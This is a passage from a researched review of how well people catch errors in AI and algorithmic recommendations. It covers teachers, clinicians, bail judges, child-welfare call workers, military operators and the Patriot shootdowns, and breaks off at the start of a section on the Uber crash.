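Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias, but whether it does harm depends on the task. Without a recommendation, people were cautious about reporting a theme, and the recommendation made them less cautious. The same change would lead a radiologist to miss fewer cancers but order more unnecessary scans. If a forensic analyst matching suspects to evidence became less cautious, there would be more false accusations. People who knew more about the task had a higher d′ but the same threshold, which Benk and Miller take as a sign that expertise doesn't protect against the shift. Their participants were members of the public solving word puzzles, so this needs testing on professionals.

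### Weighing the judgment against the AI's

Reviewers who have formed their own view must still decide how much weight to give the AI's. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested whether people give a wrong answer more weight simply because they think it came from an AI. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers could see which of the five answers were correct, so working out the fair mark took little effort. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which made the fair mark 8 and the suggestion too harsh, while others saw only one, which made the fair mark 2 and the suggestion too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the suggestion came from either a colleague or an algorithm.

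Each teacher then gave a mark. Goulas and colleagues measured how far it was from the fair mark and called this distance the grading fairness gap. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would have a gap of 3 points.

| Suggested mark | Gap, colleague's label | Gap, AI label | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11, not significant |

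When the suggestion was too harsh, the gap was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for the teachers' subject, county and other characteristics. The raw averages differ by about 14%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. That estimate is imprecise, but a test on both groups together confirmed that the label's effect depended on the direction of the error. These teachers deferred to the AI when it was strict rather than in general, so students lost marks they had earned.

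The label also explains only a small part of the problem. Teachers who thought a colleague had suggested the mark still gave marks 1.4 to 1.9 points from the fair one, and Goulas and colleagues report that teachers anchored strongly on the suggestion whoever had made it. No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so some of that difference may reflect teachers' own ideas of a fair mark, such as reluctance to give anyone a 2.

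Goulas and colleagues attribute most of the extra deference to the belief that a harsh AI is competent. The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the deference itself, because they asked teachers about the grader's ability only after the marking, and teachers rated the algorithm as less able than the colleague in both situations.

The extra deference was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology, although some of the differences between these groups and other teachers were uncertain. Beck and colleagues surveyed 1,230 of their participants about their attitudes to AI a week before the main task, and those attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Compared with people who viewed AI favourably, sceptics caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected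 more correct figures. However, the AI was wrong in four of the seven scored tables, which favoured anyone inclined to distrust it.

### Acting on a disagreement

Even a reviewer who believes the AI is wrong may let its answer stand if overruling it takes extra work. Beck and colleagues required half their participants to type in the right value whenever they marked a figure as wrong, while the other half only had to mark it. The participants who had to enter corrections marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more of the AI's errors.

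They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their accuracy didn't fall. It was 68%, against 66% for those who only marked errors, and the difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people less willing to overrule the AI, whether it was right or wrong. Beck and colleagues ask whether loan officers would behave the same way if rejecting an AI's recommendation meant additional paperwork. If so, an organisation that demands a written justification for every override, but none for agreeing, would catch fewer of the AI's errors.

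Half the participants in this experiment knew that the most accurate 10% would earn a bonus of £0.75 on top of the £1.95 they got for the task, but they did no better than the rest. The bonus may have been too small or too hard to win, or people may already have been trying as hard as they could. A more targeted reward might work better. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, paying different amounts for different targets improved people's detection of the rare ones, although rarity still had a stronger effect than reward.

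Similarly, in Mosier and colleagues' cockpit experiment, pilots whom the researchers held accountable for their decisions performed no better than the others. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people.

### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also make the opposite mistake and reject correct advice, as many people did in Berger and colleagues' datasets. Reluctance to use an algorithm's advice is called algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, which found that people avoid an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it outperforms humans overall. Professionals do this too. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), radiologists gave AI predictions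 too little weight.

Whether a person over-relies on the AI or rejects it probably depends partly on whether they already have an answer. Skitka's students were busy with the joystick and could act on the aid's announcement without reading the gauges. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had already committed to an answer when they saw the AI's, so accepting its advice meant admitting a mistake. The studies involved different tasks and different people, so this comparison is only suggestive.

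How people respond to recommendations also depends on the kind of errors they have seen. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots complied less with a collision warning system as it gave more false alarms. An AI with a low alarm threshold gives more false alarms, so radiologists could learn to ignore it, even when it correctly flags a cancer.

Evidence on first impressions is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied more on a system, and made more errors, when they saw its strengths before its weaknesses. But in their own experiment, it made no difference whether the AI's first three figures were all correct or all wrong. Participants who overlooked the early errors may have had no reason to lose trust.

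How much each fault matters depends on how often the AI is wrong. Suppose two reviewers are equally good at telling wrong recommendations from right ones (d′ = 2), but one overrules the AI readily (a threshold of 0) and the other seldom does (a threshold of 1). Each reviews 1,000 yes-or-no decisions.

| Reviewer | Catch rate | Wrong override rate | Final errors if AI is wrong 500 times | Final errors if AI is wrong 10 times |
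|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrules readily | 84% | 16% | 159 | 159 |
| Seldom overrules | 50% | 2% | 261 | 28 |

The reviewer's reluctance adds 102 errors to the final total when the AI is poor, because more of its mistakes get through, but prevents 131 when the AI is accurate, even though the reviewer still catches only half of the AI's mistakes. A low catch rate can therefore be reasonable when the AI is nearly always right, at least if all errors do equal harm. But the accurate AI makes only 10 errors on its own, and even the reluctant reviewer raises the total to 28.

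## Do clinicians catch AI errors?

In the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues, the AI gave the wrong answer for each of the last ten recordings, so participants caught an error whenever they classified one of these recordings correctly. The 24 people who saw the AI's answer first caught 65% of the errors (155 of 240 decisions), and the 24 who classified each recording before seeing the AI's answer caught 52% (125 of 240). Random guessing would have caught about 50%, because every recording was either normal or abnormal. Anyone who realised that the AI was always wrong on these recordings could have caught every error by reversing its answers.

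In the group that decided first, more than 58% of the initial answers were correct, so the wrong advice lowered this group's accuracy by at least six percentage points. Their unassisted accuracy had not changed significantly over the four blocks, which suggests that the recordings hadn't become harder. This group did worse than the other group, although deciding first was supposed to help people resist bad advice. But individual scores varied so widely (a standard deviation of about 25 points) that the gap between the groups may be due to chance.

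In the opening block, the same participants rejected too many correct answers. The AI was right on nine recordings out of ten, but they scored only 81%. If they caught 58% of its errors, as they did on average in the last block, they wrongly overrode about 16% of its correct answers. At that catch rate, overriding more than about 6.5% would make them less accurate than the AI alone. They also accepted too many wrong answers when the AI was faulty, so advice to trust it more would have made that problem worse, while advice to trust it less would have led them to reject even more correct answers.

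### Noticing that the AI has failed

Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did (37.5%). The last block even contained an extra clue, because the researchers had paired each heart sound with the picture of a different recording.

Participants' trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, and their confidence in their own classifications fell by about as much. Among those who decided first, confidence in the unassisted answers dropped although the answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues had told everyone that the AI was 96% accurate in validation, and participants did not learn during the tasks which answers were right. Those who kept disagreeing with the AI therefore had some reason to doubt themselves, and Schlicker and colleagues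 tentatively suggest that they did.

The experiment was limited because eighteen participants were final-year students, the AI's decline was much steeper than in most real failures, and everyone did the blocks in the same order, so fatigue could have affected the results. But a slower failure in a hospital may be harder to notice. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, Sánchez (2026) reviews the Epic Sepsis Model, an alert system that hundreds of US hospitals used before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who checked it against 38,455 hospital stays found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily work out either rate.

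### Planted errors in diagnostic advice

Doctors now also take advice from large language models. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on these models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors got the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the suggestions for three of the cases.

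Doctors could choose whether to consult the suggestions, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors with unaltered suggestions scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those with the flawed set scored 73.3%. The difference was 14 points after statistical adjustment. Doctors with unaltered suggestions put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed set.

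Those averages cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If the two groups did equally well on the cases without errors, the whole loss came from the other three, and doctors put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of those, or 54% using the adjusted difference. This is a rough estimate of how often doctors caught the errors, and it is probably too high, because some of them may never have opened the wrong suggestion.

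The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so it doesn't show whether training helps. A later trial of 72 doctors with AI training, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tested nudges as a further remedy.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu argued in a reply that the result shows how false information from any source affects doctors, not a particular weakness for AI advice. The trial can't rule this out, because it attributed every suggestion to ChatGPT. Giving another group the same flawed suggestions, word for word, but attributing them to a human specialist would settle the question. If those doctors also lost 14 points, the reply would be right, but if they lost five, the AI label would account for the other nine. The trial also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether flawed advice is worse than none.

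Some evidence supports the reply. Sánchez describes an experiment in which doctors received the same wrong advice, labelled as coming from either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their accuracy to a similar extent under both labels. Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label made the Greek teachers in their study more deferential only when the suggested mark was too harsh. As for the missing no-advice group, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals, whose accuracy was significantly lower with wrong AI advice than with no advice.

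The patient is harmed either way, but the objection matters to a hospital choosing a remedy. If doctors defer to any confident adviser, warnings about AI in particular will not help much. A senior colleague's opinion could mislead them in the same way.

### Wrong advice on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on this question, which Sánchez reviews, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and rate each on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast finding looks. Each mammogram had a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

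Experience helped radiologists mainly when the suggestion was wrong. In those cases, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 20% of the time, moderately experienced ones 25% and very experienced ones 46%. When the suggestion was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time.

Even so, very experienced radiologists were barely more accurate than the suggestions themselves. Across the 40 test mammograms, these rates work out to about 71% correct for very experienced radiologists and 62% for inexperienced ones, while the suggestions were 70% correct. The figures don't show how many of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions radiologists would have misread anyway, since the comparison is with cases where the suggestion was right.

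One experiment found a much larger benefit from training. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 invented breast cases with AI estimates of cancer risk that were wrong half the time. When the estimate was wrong, trainees in their first three years chose the right management in 45% of cases (34 of 75). Those in their last two years, who had completed a rotation in breast imaging, did so in 89% (67 of 75). When the AI underestimated the risk in a cancer case, the junior trainees were right 48% of the time, compared with 92% when the estimate was correct.

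Senior trainees caught errors at twice the rate of Dratsch's very experienced radiologists, more likely because their cases were written reports than because they were more skilled. Somebody had already found the growth and described it, so the reader only had to notice that the description and the risk estimate didn't match. The wrong estimates were also off by at least 33 percentage points. Senior trainees usually recognized them as wrong and gave them a median confidence rating of 1 out of 5.

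Omission errors may be harder to catch because there is no wrong statement to examine. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the NHS breast-screening service interpreted 60 examinations, once with AI prompts and once without. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The sample was small and deliberately included many AI errors. But the same readers saw the same cases both ways, so the difficulty of seeing those cancers can't fully explain the drop.

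### Errors that nobody planted

Planted errors may not resemble a real system's mistakes. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by using a working model that made errors on some images. The task, which pathologists do routinely, was to estimate what share of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. A common genetic test needs at least 25% tumour cells, and if a pathologist overestimates the share in a sample that falls short, the test can miss a mutation that should guide treatment.

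Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the share in 20 images, then repeated the task two weeks later with the AI's prediction shown. The AI reduced their average error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds. In their final estimates, the experts gave the AI's number nearly as much weight as their own first estimate (0.44 against 0.55). More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

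The results are less favourable at the 25% threshold. In 67 of the 560 estimates made with the AI, an expert switched to the AI's side of the threshold. This corrected 29 wrong judgments and made 38 right ones wrong. Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 as an automation bias rate of 7%, but the 560 include every estimate in which the AI was right and couldn't have misled anyone. If the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for five of the 20 images, for example, experts gave up a right answer in 38 of the 140 estimates where it was wrong, or 27%.

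Experts gave up right answers as often with the time limit as without it (19 times each), but time pressure made the misled estimates worse, raising their average error from 19 points to 28.

Some of the 38 may have had nothing to do with the AI. An expert's estimate could drift from 24% to 27% in two weeks and cross the threshold without AI, and no group repeated the task unassisted to measure this. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) shows that such drift can be considerable. Three professors and ten trainees diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums, first alone and three months later with an AI that was right on 95 of them.

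Doctors made 65 decisions on the five photographs that the AI got wrong. The published counts imply that they were right in 41 to 46 of these without the AI and in 33 to 38 with it, so with the AI they caught 51% to 58% of its errors. They also overrode about 8% of the AI's correct diagnoses, well above the roughly 3% at which wrong overrides would cancel out the errors caught. In a third of those wrong overrides, the doctor had given the correct diagnosis three months earlier, so ordinary inconsistency explains many of them. Haste may also have contributed, since doctors spent a median of three seconds on each photograph.

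Doctors were wrong 36% of the time on their own and 10% of the time when working with the AI. The AI alone was wrong 5% of the time. The professors were the most accurate group without the AI, but with it they were less accurate than the senior trainees (90% against 94%). When the professors disagreed with the AI, they rejected its diagnosis a third of the time, and they were right in only 42% of those cases.

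In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) used a neater method to identify which errors the AI causes. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with a simulated patient while an AI assistant listened and proposed diagnoses. The doctors could see the proposals in 140 consultations but not in the other 120, so the researchers could measure how often doctors made the same mistake as the AI without seeing its proposals.

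When the assistant's leading proposal was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 29 of 51 consultations (57%) where the doctor could see the proposal and 19 of 47 (40%) where it was hidden. Most of the matches would therefore have happened even if the proposal had been hidden, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant.

A doctor can avoid the AI's mistake and still reach the wrong diagnosis, though. The study's totals imply that the doctor's first diagnosis was right in only about six of the 51 consultations (roughly 12%) where the doctor saw a wrong proposal, and in about 14 of the 47 (roughly 30%) where the wrong proposal was hidden. These numbers are small, and the calculation assumes that doctors who agreed with a correct proposal were marked correct.

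The assistant still helped overall. One of the doctor's three diagnoses was right in 75% of consultations with the assistant, compared with 62% without it. The cases were chosen to be difficult, and one of the three authors is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

### Good advice that doctors didn't use

Doctors' failure to catch AI errors can't explain the most discussed result in this field. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 US doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All the doctors could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps.

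Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The score combines many elements of reasoning, so it doesn't measure how often doctors caught GPT-4's errors, but they clearly didn't use much of the help it could have given them.

The doctors may not have seen answers as good as those that scored 92% when GPT-4 worked alone. The researchers had refined their instructions to GPT-4 for that test, whereas the doctors typed their own questions, and 29 of the 50 had never used the model or used it less than once a month. Some doctors may also have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first idea. Sánchez notes that the trial tested none of these explanations.

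Later trials were more encouraging. Cusacovich and colleagues cite one in which doctors did modestly better with GPT-4 on patient-care tasks that revealed information in stages, and others that suggest the gain depends on training or on how the work is organised. They found a 12-point gain themselves, compared with Goh's two points, but they barred their unassisted doctors from using outside references, which Goh's comparison group could consult.

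None of this shows that a doctor improves on a strong AI. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA*, as reported by Medical Economics, argues that where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, it also outperforms the two together. The ear study fits that argument, as does the wider pattern Vaccaro and colleagues found.

### From an experiment to a hospital

Catch rates in the experiments ranged from about 12% to 89%. The last column shows, where available, how often clinicians working without the AI were right on the cases it got wrong.

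| Experiment | Share of AI outputs that were wrong | Catch rate | Right without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart sounds, AI first (Schlicker and colleagues) | 100% | 65% | — |
| Heart sounds, person first (Schlicker and colleagues) | 100% | 52% | above 58% |
| Written cases (Qazi and colleagues) | 50% | about 54–62% | — |
| Mammograms (Dratsch and colleagues) | 30% | 20–46%, by experience | — |
| Cancers the AI missed (eye-tracking study) | deliberately high | 39% | 71% |
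| Breast reports (Dusunceli Atman and colleagues) | 50% | 45% junior, 89% senior | — |
| Eardrums (Yi and colleagues) | 5% | 51–58% | 63–71% |
| Consultations (Cusacovich and colleagues) | 36% | about 12% | about 30% |

In every study that made the comparison, clinicians got fewer of these cases right with the AI than without it. I put more weight on that pattern than on any single catch rate, because catch rates depend heavily on how the researchers set up the task.

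The error rate is the most artificial part of these experiments. Dratsch's radiologists saw wrong suggestions in almost a third of test cases, far more than they would see from any system a hospital would keep. Frequent errors give people a chance to become suspicious, and the low-prevalence effect suggests that they would catch a smaller share of errors if they were rare. However, a low catch rate does less harm when the AI is seldom wrong.

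Written cases, or vignettes, probably make errors easier to catch because the writer has already picked out the relevant facts. A doctor on a ward has to find them among everything else, often while tired or interrupted. But participants knew that no patient would suffer from a mistake, so some may have tried less hard than they would at work.

Missing clinical context, however, tends to make experiments understate how often clinicians catch AI errors. The person listening to a heart recording couldn't examine the patient, order an ultrasound or ask a colleague. In practice, a radiologist assessing the 7 mm lung nodule could check a scan from two years earlier, see that the nodule had grown, and recognize that the AI's 2% score was wrong. Hospitals also have later chances to correct an error, such as follow-up visits, which single-session experiments leave out.

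Even if clinicians catch few AI errors, patients are not necessarily worse off overall. In the Swedish mammography trial, which Sánchez also reviews, screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading.

Short experiments can't show what happens to reviewers after months of working with an AI. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopy. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of procedures in the three months before its introduction and 22.4% in the three months after. The doctors may have lost some of their skill, which would also have made them worse at noticing what the AI missed. A change in the mix of patients could also explain the drop, and the study had no comparison group that carried on without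 AI to rule this out.

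## Do judges, caseworkers and operators catch errors?

Courts and welfare agencies keep records of what a computer recommended and what the official then did, so researchers outside medicine can often study real decisions. Much of the evidence comes from bail hearings in US courts, where a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Many courts give the judge a risk score that estimates how likely the person is to miss a court date or be arrested again. The score usually comes from a short points-based checklist rather than a learned model, but the judge, like any reviewer, must still decide whether to follow the recommendation or override it.

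### Judges and risk scores

Risk scores have changed judges' decisions less than reformers hoped. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of the research, concludes that the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. A 2018 brief for the American Constitution Society examined Kentucky and Virginia, where risk assessment tools recommended less incarceration for a large share of defendants. Incarceration rates barely changed, and judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Megan Stevenson's study of Kentucky, *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), found that releases rose only slightly after a 2011 law made the scores mandatory, and that the increase faded as judges returned to their old habits.

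Judges give the recommendations some weight. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests that a recommendation changes the consequences a judge faces for a decision. For example, a judge who releases someone on the tool's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime.

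None of this shows whether judges are right when they override a score, which is much harder to measure.

### The outcomes nobody sees

A court can learn whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases that person. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. When a judge overrides a recommendation to release and keeps the defendant in jail, nobody can prove that decision wrong.

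Comparing judges with an algorithm can be almost meaningless when no one knows how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*. The algorithm would have released some of the defendants the judges detained. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm is 98% if all detained defendants would have behaved well, and zero if all would have misbehaved.

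One solution is to decide at random which cases come with a score. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data from a trial of this kind in Dane County, Wisconsin. The data covered 1,891 cases in which a judge either released the person on a signature bond, with no money to pay up front, or required cash bail. The tool produced a recommendation in every case, but the judge saw it in about half of them. The rates below come from the published counts.

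| Tool's recommendation | Judge decided otherwise without seeing it | Judge decided otherwise after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail | 57% | 48% |
| All cases | 30% | 24% |

Judges who saw the recommendation went against it in about a quarter of cases, and they rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail.

Random assignment lets the trial get around the missing outcomes. Suppose 1,000 defendants go before judges with the score and 1,000 before judges without it. Because the assignment is random, both groups contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. If judges with the score release 620 of these people and judges without it release 600, the judges with the score must have demanded cash bail from about 20 fewer of them, even though nobody can identify who they are. The researchers can directly count the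 other kind of error, which is releasing someone who then misbehaves.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that showing judges the recommendation made no significant difference to either kind of error. They also found no clear sign that judges got better at choosing which recommendations to reject, either when the tool recommended cash bail or when it didn't. An earlier analysis of the same trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found suggestive evidence that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter with men it rated as risky.

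The trial had no group in which the tool decided alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate upper and lower limits for how it would have done. Those limits were tight enough to show that the tool would have demanded unnecessary cash bail from more people than the judges did. For new violent crime, its overall error rate was significantly higher than the judges'. The researchers weighted an unnecessary demand for bail at anything from a hundredth to 100 times as bad as a wrongful release, and the tool did not clearly do better than the judges at any weight.

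This is good evidence for keeping the judge, but the result depends partly on how strict the tool was. The tool recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while only 5% of defendants were linked to a new violent crime. A judge who never required bail would therefore also have a low error rate. The judges could have made fewer errors than the tool by being more lenient, without being any better at telling who was dangerous.

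### Are judges' overrides any good?

To separate leniency from skill, Angelova and colleagues compared judges with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge released 80%, they compared the misconduct rate among those defendants with the rate the algorithm would have had if it had also released 80%, starting with the lowest scores. A judge who is only more lenient than the algorithm's designers will match the algorithm's rate, while one who is better at spotting risk will have a lower rate and one who is worse will have a higher one.

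The algorithm would have released some people whom the judge detained, so this comparison also lacks some outcomes. But the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so lenient judges released the sort of people whom strict judges detained. The researchers used the lenient judges' results to estimate what would have happened if a judge had released everyone below a given score.

The judges overrode about 12% of recommendations to release and more than half of those to detain, or 18% overall. On average, their overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ten percent of the judges did better than the algorithm and 90% did worse. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

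The two groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court couldn't identify the better judges from their override rates. The groups differed in how they used facts that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and money, while the weaker judges put more on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. Years of experience made little difference, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

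Conditions were poor for catching errors. Judges generally made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant on a video link, and the prosecutor almost never attended.

*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. This response to public pressure hardly changed misconduct rates, and the judges soon returned to their usual behavior.

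A study with no risk score helps explain why good and bad overrides are hard to tell apart. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026) fitted small decision trees to the bail decisions of 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. Depending on the magistrate, between 2% and 33% of decisions didn't fit any good tree. The researchers read the records for a sample of these decisions and traced every one to a data error, charges from outside the county, or a detail that the magistrate had mentioned but the database lacked. Officials do know things that the data leave out, but much of the variation in their decisions reflects who the judge is. Different magistrates ruled the same way on similar cases only about 55% of the time, compared with 76% when the same magistrate handled both.

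### When a welfare agency displayed the wrong scores

The strongest case for human review comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers who answer the county's child abuse and neglect hotline decide whether to send an investigator, which the county calls screening in. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to predict how likely a child is to end up in foster care or be the subject of another call. It shows a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of foster care is high enough, the tool labels the call a "mandatory" screen-in, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to drop it.

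The county later discovered that some database queries had been returning zeros by mistake, so workers had seen some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the correct scores and checked what workers had done when making real decisions about children. The study covers 11,802 calls from before and after the county introduced the tool.

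Workers paid attention to the tool. The overall share of calls they screened in stayed at about 45%, but it rose from 58% to 71% among calls that should have received the mandatory label.

The call workers were best at catching scores that were too low. Among calls that displayed a score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, compared with around 30% of the rest. They screened in about the same share of calls that should have carried the mandatory label whatever score appeared, even when the displayed foster-care risk was more than 12 points too low. Many radiologists and pilots made omission errors of this kind, but the call workers seem to have avoided them almost entirely.

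Investigators' later decisions suggest the workers were right. When investigators visited the families in the 11-to-15 range, they opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low and for 15% of the others.

Workers were worse at catching scores that were too high. They screened in 66% of all calls that displayed the mandatory label and 57% of those that displayed it by mistake, so they rejected 43% of the wrong labels but also nearly a third of the correct ones. At those rates, rejecting labels would have brought decisions closer to the correct scores only if more than about 40% of the labels had been wrong. That is a harsh test, though, because a worker might reasonably drop a call with a correct high score if, say, an investigator had just visited the family.

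De-Arteaga and colleagues think that several features of the job helped:

- Workers heard the call itself, which the tool did not use.
- They could open the county's records and read the family's history. When the fault turned a past case into a zero, the correct entry was still there on another screen.
- They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the records without it.

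The tool also gave no reasons for its scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues are unsure whether that helped. A list of the tool's inputs might have exposed the zeros, or workers might have trusted the list and stopped opening the records.

This fault was unusually easy to catch because it corrupted the tool's copy of the data but not the workers' copy. If a model had learned a wrong pattern from correct records, workers would have no such mismatch to notice. The study also measures error against what the tool should have displayed, not against what happened to the child. Workers hired after the tool was introduced may never learn to work without it.

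Review can also help when the score is working properly. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* reports a randomized evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. With the score, more of the highest-risk children received services or went into foster care, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment. Supervisors did better with the score than without it, but this result doesn't show how often they caught a wrong score.

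### Cadets and aircraft

Unlike the call workers, soldiers often don't have time to look something up. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

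In the easier rounds, where people could see everything they needed, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told the adviser had been extensively tested, while the public changed theirs about as often either way.

The 92% figure overstates how often cadets caught the AI's errors, because someone who had already made the same mistake as the AI had no reason to switch and so didn't count as following bad advice. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, which is little better than guessing. If they did about as well in the easier rounds, then when the AI was wrong, cadets got the right answer in roughly 69% of cases and the public in 34%. Much of the cadets' advantage would then come from being better at the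 task.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. That figure appears to include people who were already right and kept their answer, so it is probably a poor measure of distrust of AI.

The researchers credit West Point's training only tentatively, because their experiment can't separate its effect from other differences between the cadets and the public. The cadets were volunteers from one course, and they took the test in 2025, three years after the public did.

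### The Patriot shootdowns

In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet near the Kuwaiti border and killed both crew members. The software had classified the plane as a missile heading for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 board of inquiry report, the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

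The crew had little information to check the classification against. The plane didn't answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see wider air traffic. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats in general, not on spotting false alarms. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the plane as its course changed.

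Ten days later, another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The task force recommended giving operators more control.

The task force also noted that real targets were rare. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the campaign, while Iraq launched nine ballistic missile attacks. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 5,000 for a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms, almost as many as there were real attacks. A crew that had learned to trust the system would have greatly overestimated the chance that an alarm was real.

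More scepticism doesn't always prevent errors. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system was right, but the crew rejected its output under extreme stress.

### The Uber crash

In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, was driving itself when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if anything went wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last few seconds in its 2019 report:

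| Time before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
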